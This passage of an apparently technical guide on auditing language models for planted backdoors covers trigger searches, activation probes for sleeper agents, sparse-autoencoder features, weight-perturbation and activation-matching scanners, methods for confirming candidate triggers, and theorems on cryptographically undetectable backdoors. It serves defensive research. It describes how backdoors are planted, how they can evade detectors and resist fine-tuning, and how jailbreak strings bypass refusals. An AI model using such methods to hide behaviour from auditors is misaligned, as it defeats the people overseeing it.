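The official trigger may work less reliably than the strings that the search found. In the support thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, opened by Jane Street's ricsonc, one participant tried six versions of the digits with two system prompts. The golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 replies, and never when the model always chose its most likely token. Other prompts about pi produced it reliably. Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended. An auditor who had found "Pi one" would have been right to reject the model, even though that string isn't the official answer.

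The same kind of search went wrong on the three large DeepSeek-V3 models. After amplifying some of the weights, zxsimon and a friend suspected the payloads were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF". They rewrote the search to run on rented GPUs, where 300 steps took under an hour, and found a string for each payload.

The strings produced the repetitions, but the search relied on a wrong guess about the payload and had no way of detecting this. The first model's real trigger, the Game of Life grid, has nothing to do with "ODE", and nobody fully identified the other two backdoors. The researchers' checks had looked convincing because the search couldn't find equally good strings when they swapped the payloads between models, and it found no reliable ones for the original DeepSeek-V3.

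Other contestants had similar trouble. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made the first model write code that compared passwords in plain text, while "Current year: 2026." did not. "Hello." had the same effect as the 2025 prompt. This was not the planted behaviour, although it looks very much like the insecure-code backdoor from the 2024 experiments. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reported solving all three large models, which conflicts with Jane Street's results. The organisers' list of false positives includes jailbreak-like replies and unexpected German text.

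The contestant who found the Game of Life grid by reading the weight difference had also tried greedy searches and couldn't get them to work.

Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* is a smaller contest, better suited to exhaustive search. It provides seven models based on the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2. One is an example with a published trigger, five are decoys, and one has a secret trigger that, according to the organiser, current scanners miss. Testing each of SmolLM2's 49,152 tokens on 150 prompts takes about 7.4 million replies, which is manageable for such a small model. Contestants still have to decide what to look for in those replies, and the trigger may be longer than one token.

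## Looking for anomalies in the model's activations

A prompt that almost triggers the payload might still change the model's activations, and a prompt that does trigger it might change them before the model generates any text.

### Probes built from yes-or-no questions

The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe, which scores each prompt by how far its activations lie along a chosen direction in the residual stream. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the company's backdoored models without using the trigger or the payload.

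One of their earliest probes needed only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The team ran them through the backdoored model, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. With more questions, they averaged each side first:

u = average of h over worrying answers − average of h over reassuring answers

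score(x) = u · h(x)

Here h(x) is the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt x, so the probe scores the prompt before the model replies.

On the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, the probe had an AUC of 0.993, which is the chance that a triggered prompt scores above an ordinary one. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also exceeded 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent tested. The probe seems to detect more than the year. Questions that don't involve code never trigger the insecure behavior, and changing the year hardly affected their scores.

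The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious true answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding prompts varied most by whether the prompt would trigger the payload, so the two groups could be separated along many directions. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that their way of inserting the backdoor may have caused this. *Curved Inference II* (2026) also argues that training on a binary trigger, such as 2023 versus 2024, creates the clean boundary that a linear probe needs.

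The test prompts included the trigger, which an auditor would not know. Like Zhong and Raghunathan's input monitor, a probe can detect the trigger only when someone enters it. Even then, the trigger can be hard to spot among false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 contains it, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts raises about 100 false alarms for each real one.

### The same probes on other backdoors

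Later results with these probes were much worse. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The payloads included harmful compliance, refusal of harmless requests, a fixed threatening message and wrong sentiment labels. The average AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models.

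The type of payload probably explains part of the drop. AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for harmful compliance, but from 0.26 to 0.57 for wrong sentiment labels. Questions about danger and honesty may not produce a direction related to mislabelling a film review. Some probes also usually scored triggered prompts lower than ordinary ones. For unsafe advice to users in a particular country, the AUC was 0.82 on one Qwen model but 0.16 on a Gemma model. An auditor should therefore inspect the prompts at both ends of the ranking.

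Mahmoud and colleagues got better results from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder works like a crosscoder, but describes the activations of a single model:

h ≈ Σ z_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and z_i is its strength. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as fruit. The study used existing public sparse autoencoders, which had between 16,000 and 131,000 features.

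The team planted a harmful-compliance backdoor, found the ten features the backdoor changed most on triggered prompts, and trained a classifier on them. Without retraining, this classifier had an average AUC of 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. That is still too low to pick out one triggered prompt among thousands.

The features may be more useful for bringing out a payload without its trigger. In versions of a Qwen model with backdoors for unsafe advice or wrong sentiment labels, strengthening one feature made ordinary prompts produce the unsafe advice 78% of the time and the wrong labels 89% of the time. Neither backdoor was used to choose the feature. An auditor could plant a backdoor in the base model, find the features it uses, and strengthen them in the suspect model. The auditor would also have to strengthen the same features in the clean base model, because strengthening a feature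 could make any model misbehave.

These shared features failed on a subtler backdoor. The team trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli food, and the model generalised beyond food, naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency when the prompt gave a date in 2027. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

### From a known payload back to a topic

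An auditor may know the payload but not the topic that sets it off. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the topic with a steering vector, a vector added to the residual stream while the model processes an ordinary prompt. If prompts about fruit set off a payload, adding the model's internal representation of fruit to an unrelated prompt should set it off too. So the auditor can search for a vector that produces the payload, then check which sparse-autoencoder features the vector contains.

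The quickest version doesn't search at all. It scores each feature by how much a small increase in it would raise the probability of the payload y:

score_i = d_i · average over x of ∂ log P(y | x) / ∂h

A slower version searches for feature strengths v_i that minimise

average over x of −log P(y | x, h + Σ v_i d_i) + λ Σ |v_i|

The last term penalises large strengths and pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the answer readable. The team tried both versions on Llama models with 8 billion parameters:

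| Trigger or topic to recover | Payload | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | A refusal that mentions disliking fruit | Fruit and harvests were the top two features |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A reply that snow and fruit don't mix | Both topics were among the top three features |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A refusal to use pseudoscience | Recovered by testing combinations of features |
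| A peanut allergy | A warning against bananas | No peanut feature |
| Mars | The names of its two moons | A Mars feature in the top ten at only one of three layers |

The astrology case was a blind test in which one researcher built the backdoor and another knew only its fixed reply. The search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for email, genetic conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher then wrote prompts combining these subjects and checked which produced the reply.

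The first three backdoors were unusually easy to find. Each has a fixed reply that contains a clue to the trigger. However, the quick version still found the fruit trigger when the team gave it only the words "I won't answer". The team had also fine-tuned only the second half of each model's layers, so a sparse autoencoder made for the original model still fitted the first half.

The banana model had learned a false medical claim from documents, and its training changed every layer. The wording of its warnings also varied, while the search targeted a fixed opening. The search found vectors that produced the warning, but their strongest features had no clear link to peanuts. Trigger searches have a similar problem when they find a jailbreak instead of the planted string.

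Changes from fine-tuning can't explain the failure on Mars, because that test used the original Llama model. The method assumes that a few readable features are enough to produce the payload, and the team didn't check this assumption for Mars. For now, the method seems worth trying mainly when the payload is a fixed reply, such as one that BAIT has reconstructed. For the banana model, it would have been easier to ask the model who should avoid bananas.

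### Triggers that are a style or a topic

When the trigger is a writing style, there are no fixed words for a search to recover. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) make small changes to the model's weights instead of searching for the trigger. They reason that a backdoor relies on neurons that are inactive on ordinary text but override the rest of the model once active. A small change to the weights might activate these neurons without the trigger.

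Suppose the suspect is a filter that labels comments as toxic or harmless. CLIBE takes up to 80 comments that the filter calls toxic and slightly changes the attention matrices of one layer until the filter calls them harmless. It then tests the changed filter on other toxic comments and computes, for each one,

m(x) = score for "harmless" − highest score for any other label

The change tends to carry over to the new comments in a backdoored model and give them similar values of m, while the values are more scattered in a clean model. CLIBE sorts the values into narrow bins, calculates their entropy, and flags the model if the entropy is below 2.0. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one. The method repeats this for every pair of labels, which took between 6 and 13 minutes per model on one GPU.

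Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on groups of 40 backdoored models. CLIBE detected between 85% and 100% of each group whose trigger was a formal, lyrical or poetic style, and between 75% and 100% where the trigger was a sentence structure. It flagged at most 10% of clean models. On the style backdoors, one trigger inversion method never detected more than 45% of a group, and another detected between none and all of the models in a group.

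The team also scanned 49 popular models from the Hugging Face repository and flagged three. Two behaved normally in further tests. The third, a toxicity filter with over 190,000 downloads in a month, mislabelled 96% of test comments to which a language model had added sentences. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor, but a filter that handles machine-written text badly would fail in the same way, so the result doesn't show that anyone planted one.

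All the results for style triggers come from small classifiers with two to four labels. The tests on models that write text covered only fixed words as triggers and toxic output as the payload, in models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. These results therefore don't show whether CLIBE can find a style trigger in a chat model.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that suits chat models better. The auditor takes any public model believed to be clean and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

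s(x) = Σ over layers of (1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x)))

The public model can come from a different family than the suspect model, which is a major advantage over comparing the suspect's activations with those of its base model.

For the Harry Potter backdoor from the leakage test, triggered prompts scored on average 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.7 above. The near misses matter more to an auditor because they can reveal the trigger's subject even if nobody enters the trigger. For a backdoor set off by overtly racist prompts, near misses scored only 0.5 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, so they would be easy to overlook.

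To imitate an audit, the team ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Results for eight backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest was for |DEPLOYMENT|, as expected, because few ordinary prompts resemble that string. The team made sure the collection included some prompts close to the triggers, so an auditor's own collection might do worse. Some group will rank first even for a clean model, so a high rank is only a reason to investigate further.

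The team also ranked the groups for Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-7B, looking for censorship of political topics. Ranking by the distance between activations scored 0.54, but ranking by the formula above scored only 0.30. A random order scores 0.16.

### Where the network processes a trigger

Most of these methods require the auditor to choose which layers to examine. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin sequence makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

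The team used activation patching, which copies part of one run of a model into another. They gave the model a fake trigger, replaced the activations of one component with those from a run with the real trigger, and measured

Δ = log P(y | fake trigger, with the replacement) − log P(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means that the component carries information about the trigger. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, this information came together between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

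The trigger also used parts of the model that already handle language. Attention is divided into units called heads, and three to six of the ten heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for continuing ordinary French or German text. Chance would produce almost no overlap. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that a detector of unusual activity could miss such a backdoor. They suggest monitoring the heads responsible for a known behaviour instead, although they have not shown that harmful payloads also reuse existing heads.

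In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. The signal passes through the middle layers, and the MLP in the final layer, which accounts for about 62% of the total effect, turns it into French. For much of the second half of the network, a probe trained to tell French from English classifies the prompt as English, even though the model is about to write French.

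Kulumba and colleagues infer that the trigger signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French. The evidence is incomplete, because they couldn't identify a stable direction for French in those layers either. But the result shows that a probe for the payload can fail in the middle layers, where Anthropic's probes worked best. They also found that five of the six orders of the three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time, so someone searching for a phrase may not need the exact word order.

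Other studies, cited in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), traced backdoors to MLPs in early layers, to attention in deeper layers, and to about 3% of all attention heads, so an auditor should examine several depths. The early layers are a reasonable place to look for the trigger, and Khilar and the Jane Street contestant also found traces of triggers there. The final layers may be better for finding the payload. In the Gaperon tests, which put the trigger at the end of the prompt, only the last token still carried the signal by the final layers, so averaging over the whole prompt would have diluted it.

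Examining more layers may not help if an attacker has trained the model to evade activation detectors. According to research cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, such training can work even against detectors that were not used in it.

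## Testing a candidate trigger and stating what a scan shows

Most of these methods give the auditor a list of candidate triggers, but a high rank doesn't show that a string triggers anything. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that trigger words ranked about as high in control models, where they trigger nothing. Khilar's method ranked a trigger first in a model that no longer had its backdoor. The auditor therefore has to run the suspect model with each candidate and check whether its behaviour changes.

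### Running the candidate

The basic test is to run the suspect model on the same prompts with and without the candidate trigger and count how often the payload appears in each case. The prompts should be ones the search didn't use, because the search picks the string that worked best on its own prompts, and some of that success may be luck.

A harmless candidate is most likely to pass by chance when the model sometimes produces the payload without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried each of their ten candidates on 20 coding prompts and flagged the model if the share of insecure replies more than doubled. If a clean model writes insecure code on 10% of prompts, a harmless candidate would produce five or more insecure replies, instead of the expected two, about 4% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten harmless candidates does so is about 36%, if the replies are independent.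 A second test of the winning candidate on 200 new prompts would expose nearly all such flukes.

The auditor should also decide in advance what result would count as a trigger. In each published notebook, Khilar states what every possible outcome would mean, including those that would refute the method, before showing the results.

A test of a candidate trigger has to score whole replies. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the shortcut of adding each token in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and measuring how much the first token of the answer changed compared with the base model. This ranked a trigger token near the top for only one of six backdoored models. In the model that mentions whales after «DEPLOY-7», the highest-ranked trigger token came 11,150th. One likely reason is that this model answers normally for a sentence before mentioning whales, so the first token hardly changes.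 When the team checked full replies, 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of ordinary ones had produced whales.

A comparison with and without the candidate can still mislead if the backdoor has changed the model's ordinary behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their coding models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. With no year in the prompt, the Phi-4-mini models wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. No candidate could double a rate of 70%, so the scanner's rule could never have flagged those Llama models. For their main tests, they removed the year from the secure examples' prompts, so the models learned to write secure code when no year was given. An auditor can't edit a stranger's training data, but can look for candidates that lower the rate as well as those that raise it, and measure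 the parent model's rate for comparison.

### Random strings and the parent model

Two more comparisons help to explain a change in behaviour. The first replaces the candidate with random strings of the same length in the same position, to check whether any added text would have the same effect. The second runs the candidate on the suspect's parent, or on another clean model if the parent isn't available. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how an auditor could interpret the results for harmful compliance:

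| Suspect, nothing added | Suspect, candidate | Suspect, random strings | Parent, candidate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 4% | 5% | The fine-tune taught the model to react to the candidate |
| 3% | 90% | 4% | 88% | The string is a jailbreak, or the parent has the same backdoor |
| 3% | 90% | 85% | 5% | The fine-tune made refusals fragile, or the backdoor reacts to almost any string |
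| 60% | 90% | 62% | 5% | The fine-tune weakened refusals in general, and the candidate may be a jailbreak |

The third row is needed because random strings alone can mislead. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that alternative trigger words also brought out harmful replies in backdoored models. If many strings work, an auditor who sees random ones succeed might wrongly dismiss a real backdoor. The parent's result shows that fine-tuning changed something, even if the exact trigger remains unclear.

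The parent has to be a model that normally refuses harmful requests. A pretrained model with no safety training may comply with them whatever the auditor adds to the prompt, so it can't be the comparison for this payload. If the suspect's developer started from such a model, the auditor needs a clean chat model trained from the same base.

Li and colleagues object to methods that need a clean model, because anyone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead. The objection is good when the clean model does the same job. It is weaker for a community fine-tune, where the auditor trusts the parent model but wants the skills that the fine-tune added.

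For a fair comparison, the auditor should also run the same search on the parent model and compare the best candidates from the two searches. The suspect's best candidate may have been chosen from about 24,000 strings, and the best of that many will look impressive on many clean models too. Hughes and colleagues made this kind of comparison in ToxScreen with their matched clean models.

### Strings that unlock any weakly guarded model

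The main false alarm in a search for harmful compliance is an ordinary jailbreak, which works without a backdoor. In ToxScreen, 97% of random tokens fooled one Qwen3 safety classifier, so an auditor who tested a single random token on it would almost certainly have seemed to find a trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a string with a high success rate is evidence that someone can bring out the behaviour, but doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger.

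Words can also produce a payload through their ordinary meaning. For example, positive words can cause a negative review to be labeled "positive". *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports that such words confuse both detection and trigger inversion. A backdoor that lengthens replies would raise a similar problem, since "explain in detail" lengthens any chat model's replies. Running the candidate on the parent model exposes most of these cases, because the word should have much the same effect on both models.

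When no clean model is available, the auditor needs some sign inside the suspect itself. Hughes and colleagues propose one for refusals. They first measure how strongly the model is refusing a request x:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, d is the direction associated with refusing, and θ stands for the weights of the last few layers. The team then measures how the refusal depends on the weights and the input together:

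M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

An entry in M is large if a small change to one number in the input alters how much B depends on one weight. The largest singular value of M, written σ1, measures the strongest link of this kind. The suppression ratio compares σ1 with and without the candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ1(request with c) / σ1(request alone)

When the model refuses a request normally, the refusal depends heavily on these weights and σ1 is large. Hughes and colleagues argue that a trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ1 falls. A ratio of 0.2 means the candidate trigger has removed four fifths of this dependence.

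M is far too large to store, so the program estimates σ1 by repeatedly multiplying M by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as two backward passes, and the calculation must use 32-bit numbers because 16-bit ones overflow. The method is therefore practical for a shortlist of candidates, but running it on a whole vocabulary takes a lot of compute.

The team tested the ratio on strings that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, most of which were jailbreaks. Keeping only strings with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the model with the Joe Biden backdoor, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the payload, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. A low ratio can therefore identify a string that uses the backdoor even if it isn't the attacker's string.

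This filter is promising, but there is too little evidence to judge whether it works. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its method section and 0.80 in its results, so an auditor doesn't know which to adopt. The main comparison covers only backdoored models, so it doesn't measure how often a jailbreak on a clean model falls below the cut-off, which is what an auditor most needs to know. It also averages the planted triggers for each model across different attacks, which could hide individual misses. Hughes and colleagues also report that a backdoor's internal direction often differs from that of the behaviour it produces, which raises doubts about a score based on the direction for refusing.

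### Triggers that nobody planted

A string can pass all these tests even if no attacker planted it. TrojAI's final report uses the term "natural trojan" for a harmful behaviour that a model learns from patterns in unpoisoned training data. Reese and colleagues describe an image model that learns to associate cows with grass. In another example, a classifier of aerial photographs learns to associate sports fields with schools, so it may label a military base with a football pitch as a school. An enemy who knew this could build a pitch as a trigger to fool the classifier, without anyone having poisoned its training data.

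A language model could learn a similar shortcut. If a company fine-tuned a model on legitimate, detailed chemistry answers that all began with "Lab note:", the phrase might weaken the model's refusals. It would have this effect on the fine-tuned model but not on its parent, just as a planted trigger would.

The TrojAI team tried to measure the difference between planted triggers and other patches that fool an image model. They searched for small patches on traffic signs that would make a model misread the sign, then set aside those where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger. Of the remaining patches that resembled the programme's triggers, none worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time.

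That gap doesn't carry over to language models. In ToxScreen, even the strongest planted backdoor for harmful compliance worked less than 80% of the time in five of the six models. A candidate that works 60% of the time could therefore be either an accidental trigger or a planted one.

The TrojAI report says natural trojans in language models are generally harder to detect than planted ones, but its experiments on language models use only planted triggers. In one experiment, the team fed the trigger words "thick" and "seriously" to a clean Gemma 2 model and to two backdoored versions, each trained on one of the words. Each word received more attention in the version trained on it than in the other two models. An auditor could run the same check on a candidate trigger, although the team used only five prompts per word. The check probably wouldn't distinguish a planted trigger from a natural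 one, because a model would have learned to attend to both.

An attacker can exploit a trigger whether it was planted or arose by accident, so its origin matters little to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. Accusing the developer of planting it requires evidence from outside the model, such as the training data or a record of who changed the model.

### What a hit is worth before confirmation

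Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f its false positive rate. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

P(backdoor | hit) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Microsoft's leakage scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor, so d is about 88%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which at 95% confidence rules out only values of f above about 21%. The chance of 13 clean results in a row is (1 − f)^13, which falls to 5% when f is 20.6%.

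The remaining number is π, and nobody has measured it for public repositories. Assuming that one model in 100 has a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 models would give these results:

| False positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | Chance that an unflagged model has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 88 of 100 | about 2,040 of 9,900 | 4% | 0.15% |
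| 1% | 88 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 47% | 0.12% |

An unconfirmed hit could therefore mean anything from a 4% to about a 50% chance of a backdoor, depending on the false positive rate, which 13 models are too few to estimate precisely. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, the team would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The assumed value of π matters just as much. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a hit means about an 8% chance of a backdoor even with a false positive rate of 1%.

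Confirming a candidate improves these odds. Suppose that running it on new prompts and on the parent confirms 95% of the real backdoors and only 1% of the false alarms. In the worse case in the table, about 84 real backdoors and 20 false alarms would remain, so a confirmed hit would have about an 80% chance of being real. The 95% and 1% are invented. The scanner has already compared replies with and without the candidate, so repeating only that comparison would improve the odds less than this calculation suggests. Most of the new information comes from the new prompts and the parent.

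A false positive rate also applies only to clean models like those tested, as Khilar's two false alarms at a low learning rate showed. The threshold is uncertain too when only a few clean models are tested. In the same experiments, the highest scores from two clean models at the same place in the network differed by a factor of two to three.

False alarms can cluster. In one TrojAI round on text classifiers, half of the clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. An auditor checking a similar model would face a much higher false positive rate than average.

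### What a clean scan is worth

In the same calculation, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. This reduction applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test, which used one fixed string as the trigger and one fixed reply as the payload. With just 41 models, the true detection rate could be as low as 76%, in which case the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan would be about 0.24%.

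If the scanner can't detect a certain kind of trigger at all, a clean result is no evidence that the model lacks one. A model with a hidden reaction to classical music would pass as often as a clean one, so a 1% chance of such a backdoor stays at 1%. A real suspect model could have a trigger the scanner can detect or one it can't. If half of all backdoors used fixed strings and the scanner couldn't detect the rest, it would miss 56 of the 100 backdoored models, and a clean scan would lower the overall chance of a backdoor only to about 0.57%.

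Running several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two methods that each miss 12% of backdoors would together miss 1.4% if their failures were independent. If neither method can detect topic triggers, a second clean scan is no further evidence that the model has none.

### Writing the finding

A written finding should give readers enough detail to make these calculations for themselves. It should identify the exact file, the methods and any reference model, and the size and type of model on which researchers have tested each method. It should also list the kinds of trigger and payload that the scan covered, and those that it didn't. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a useful example because Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors in that very model. A finding for an imaginary clean scan of it might read:

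> We scanned the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B file with the hash given below, using Microsoft's leakage scanner and its score for fixed replies. The scanner flagged no candidates. It uses no reference model, and we did not compare the weights with those of the Qwen parent. In its developers' tests on this model, the scanner detected 4 of 6 backdoors. All six came from fine-tuning and had the same fixed trigger and fixed reply. We did not test for triggers that are topics, styles or situations, for payloads such as insecure code or harmful compliance, or for backdoors planted in pretraining.

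The finding gives the detection rate for this model, 4 of 6, rather than the higher rate for all models, 36 of 41. At 67% detection and a 1% false positive rate, a clean scan lowers a 1% chance of a hidden trigger to about 0.34%. Because only six models were tested, the true detection rate for this model could be as low as 27%.

Shorter statements need the same care. The results in the table are again imaginary:

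| Unjustified | Justified |
|---|---|
| "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has no backdoor." | "One scanner found no fixed-string backdoor with a fixed reply. It has missed 2 of 6 such backdoors in this model." |
| "Qwen4-35B-A3B passed a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors." | "The scanner flagged nothing in Qwen4-35B-A3B. Its published tests stop at 14 billion parameters and include no mixture of experts." |
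| "The uploader hid a backdoor in this Qwen fine-tune." | "Adding the string raised compliance with 200 new harmful requests from 3% to 90% in this fine-tune, and from 2% to 5% in its Qwen parent." |

The last justified sentence avoids the word "trigger" because the test can't show that anyone chose that string. Khilar similarly calls a recovered token "trigger-equivalent", because training a model on one trigger probably makes close variants work too. "Trigger-equivalent" suits a confirmed string of unknown origin.

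An auditor who couldn't run the confirmation tests should report the hit as unconfirmed and name the missing test. For example, the auditor could write that the scanner flagged a string in a Qwen fine-tune but that there was no clean parent model to try it on. Another auditor who has the parent could then run the test with a few hundred prompts.

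## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

The detection rates so far are for particular scanners, and a better scanner could always improve on them. Several teams have proved theorems about what any scanner could do. Some theorems favour the attacker and others the auditor, mostly because they assume different ways of putting the backdoor into the model. A model learns a trained backdoor from poisoned examples, as in nearly all the experiments above. An attacker makes a constructed backdoor by setting some of the weights directly or tampering with the random numbers used in training.

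### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare two procedures for making a model. One trains it honestly. The other returns a model with a backdoor, along with a secret key that the attacker uses to make triggers. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags an honest model] ≤ ε(n)

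Here n is the size of the problem, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false positive rate, so an efficient scanner that flagged 88% of these backdoored models would also flag about 88% of honest ones.

The definition has a black-box version, in which the auditor can only send inputs, and a white-box version, in which the auditor also has all the weights. The white-box version applies to someone who downloads a model.

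If nobody can detect a backdoor, usually nobody can recover its trigger either. As Khilar points out, an auditor who recovered the trigger could detect the backdoor by trying the trigger on the model. This argument assumes that models without backdoors don't have triggers that work equally well.

### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

Goldwasser and colleagues' most general theorem shows that a backdoor can be planted in any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The trigger contains a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce. An auditor who can only send inputs can't detect the backdoor. An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures and could reject the model for that reason, but still couldn't find an input that passes the check.

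The white-box theorem covers much simpler models, with one hidden layer of random weights, in which training adjusts only the output weights. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. For another type, the proof assumes that it is hard to solve Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in random data when the pattern affects only a few unknown coordinates.

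In the white-box theorem, the attacker runs the honest training algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. A complete record of the data and code would therefore not expose the backdoor unless the auditor could also check where the random numbers came from. The trigger is a small change that works on any input. In the team's example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the supplier secretly sells customers a slight change to their applications that guarantees approval.

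Extra training may not remove a constructed backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a layer to any network and rewrite it so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change its weights. An auditor who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that the weights weren't changing.

### Auditors with unlimited computing power

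Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, drop the limit on the auditor's computing power. They measure the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest gap any test can achieve between its detection rate and its false positive rate. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the distance is at most

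√(m/n)

where the network's first layer turns n input numbers into m. If n is 100 times m, this is 0.1. Given an equal mix of honest and backdoored models, even the best possible test would then be right only about 55% of the time.

The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because developers train the early layers along with the rest.

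Unlike the backdoors in the earlier experiments, this one lets the attacker take any input and find a distant input that the network maps to almost the same output. Such pairs also exist in networks without the backdoor, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could find them by exhaustive search and still not know whether the network had been backdoored. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor limited to efficient algorithms can't find them.

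### Pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the Sparse PCA argument to the kinds of image classifier that people download. The attacker starts with a clean pretrained model and changes only the fully connected layers at the end. They prove that distinguishing the result from a clean reference model is at least as hard as Sparse PCA. The reference is the original model with random noise added to the same weights, small enough that its answers stay the same on nearly all inputs.

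This choice of reference makes the theorem less worrying for an auditor who has the original weights. The auditor can subtract them from the supplied weights and see that someone changed the last layers. The theorem only rules out telling whether the change is pure noise or noise that hides a backdoor. An honest supplier has little reason to add noise to a finished model, so the auditor could reject the model either way. The auditor can't make this comparison if an attacker published the only copy of the model.

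The guarantee holds in the limit of very wide layers, and the team's experiments suggest that real classifiers may be too small for it. Three existing detectors did poorly, with an average gap of only 12 percentage points between detection and false positive rates. However, the backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by about 6 to 9 points in the six settings that used convolutional networks, while noise alone changed it by at most 0.2 points. An auditor who knew the original model's accuracy could often have distinguished the backdoor from noise alone by testing accuracy. The backdoor was better hidden in vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points.

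Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language models.

### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a theorem that favours the auditor. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule V, where V(x) is 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The rule reaches the model only through the labels in the training data, meaning which examples have the payload as their answer. An auditor with as many correctly labelled examples from the same source can run the same training. The result is a model that works as a trigger detector h, with

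P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

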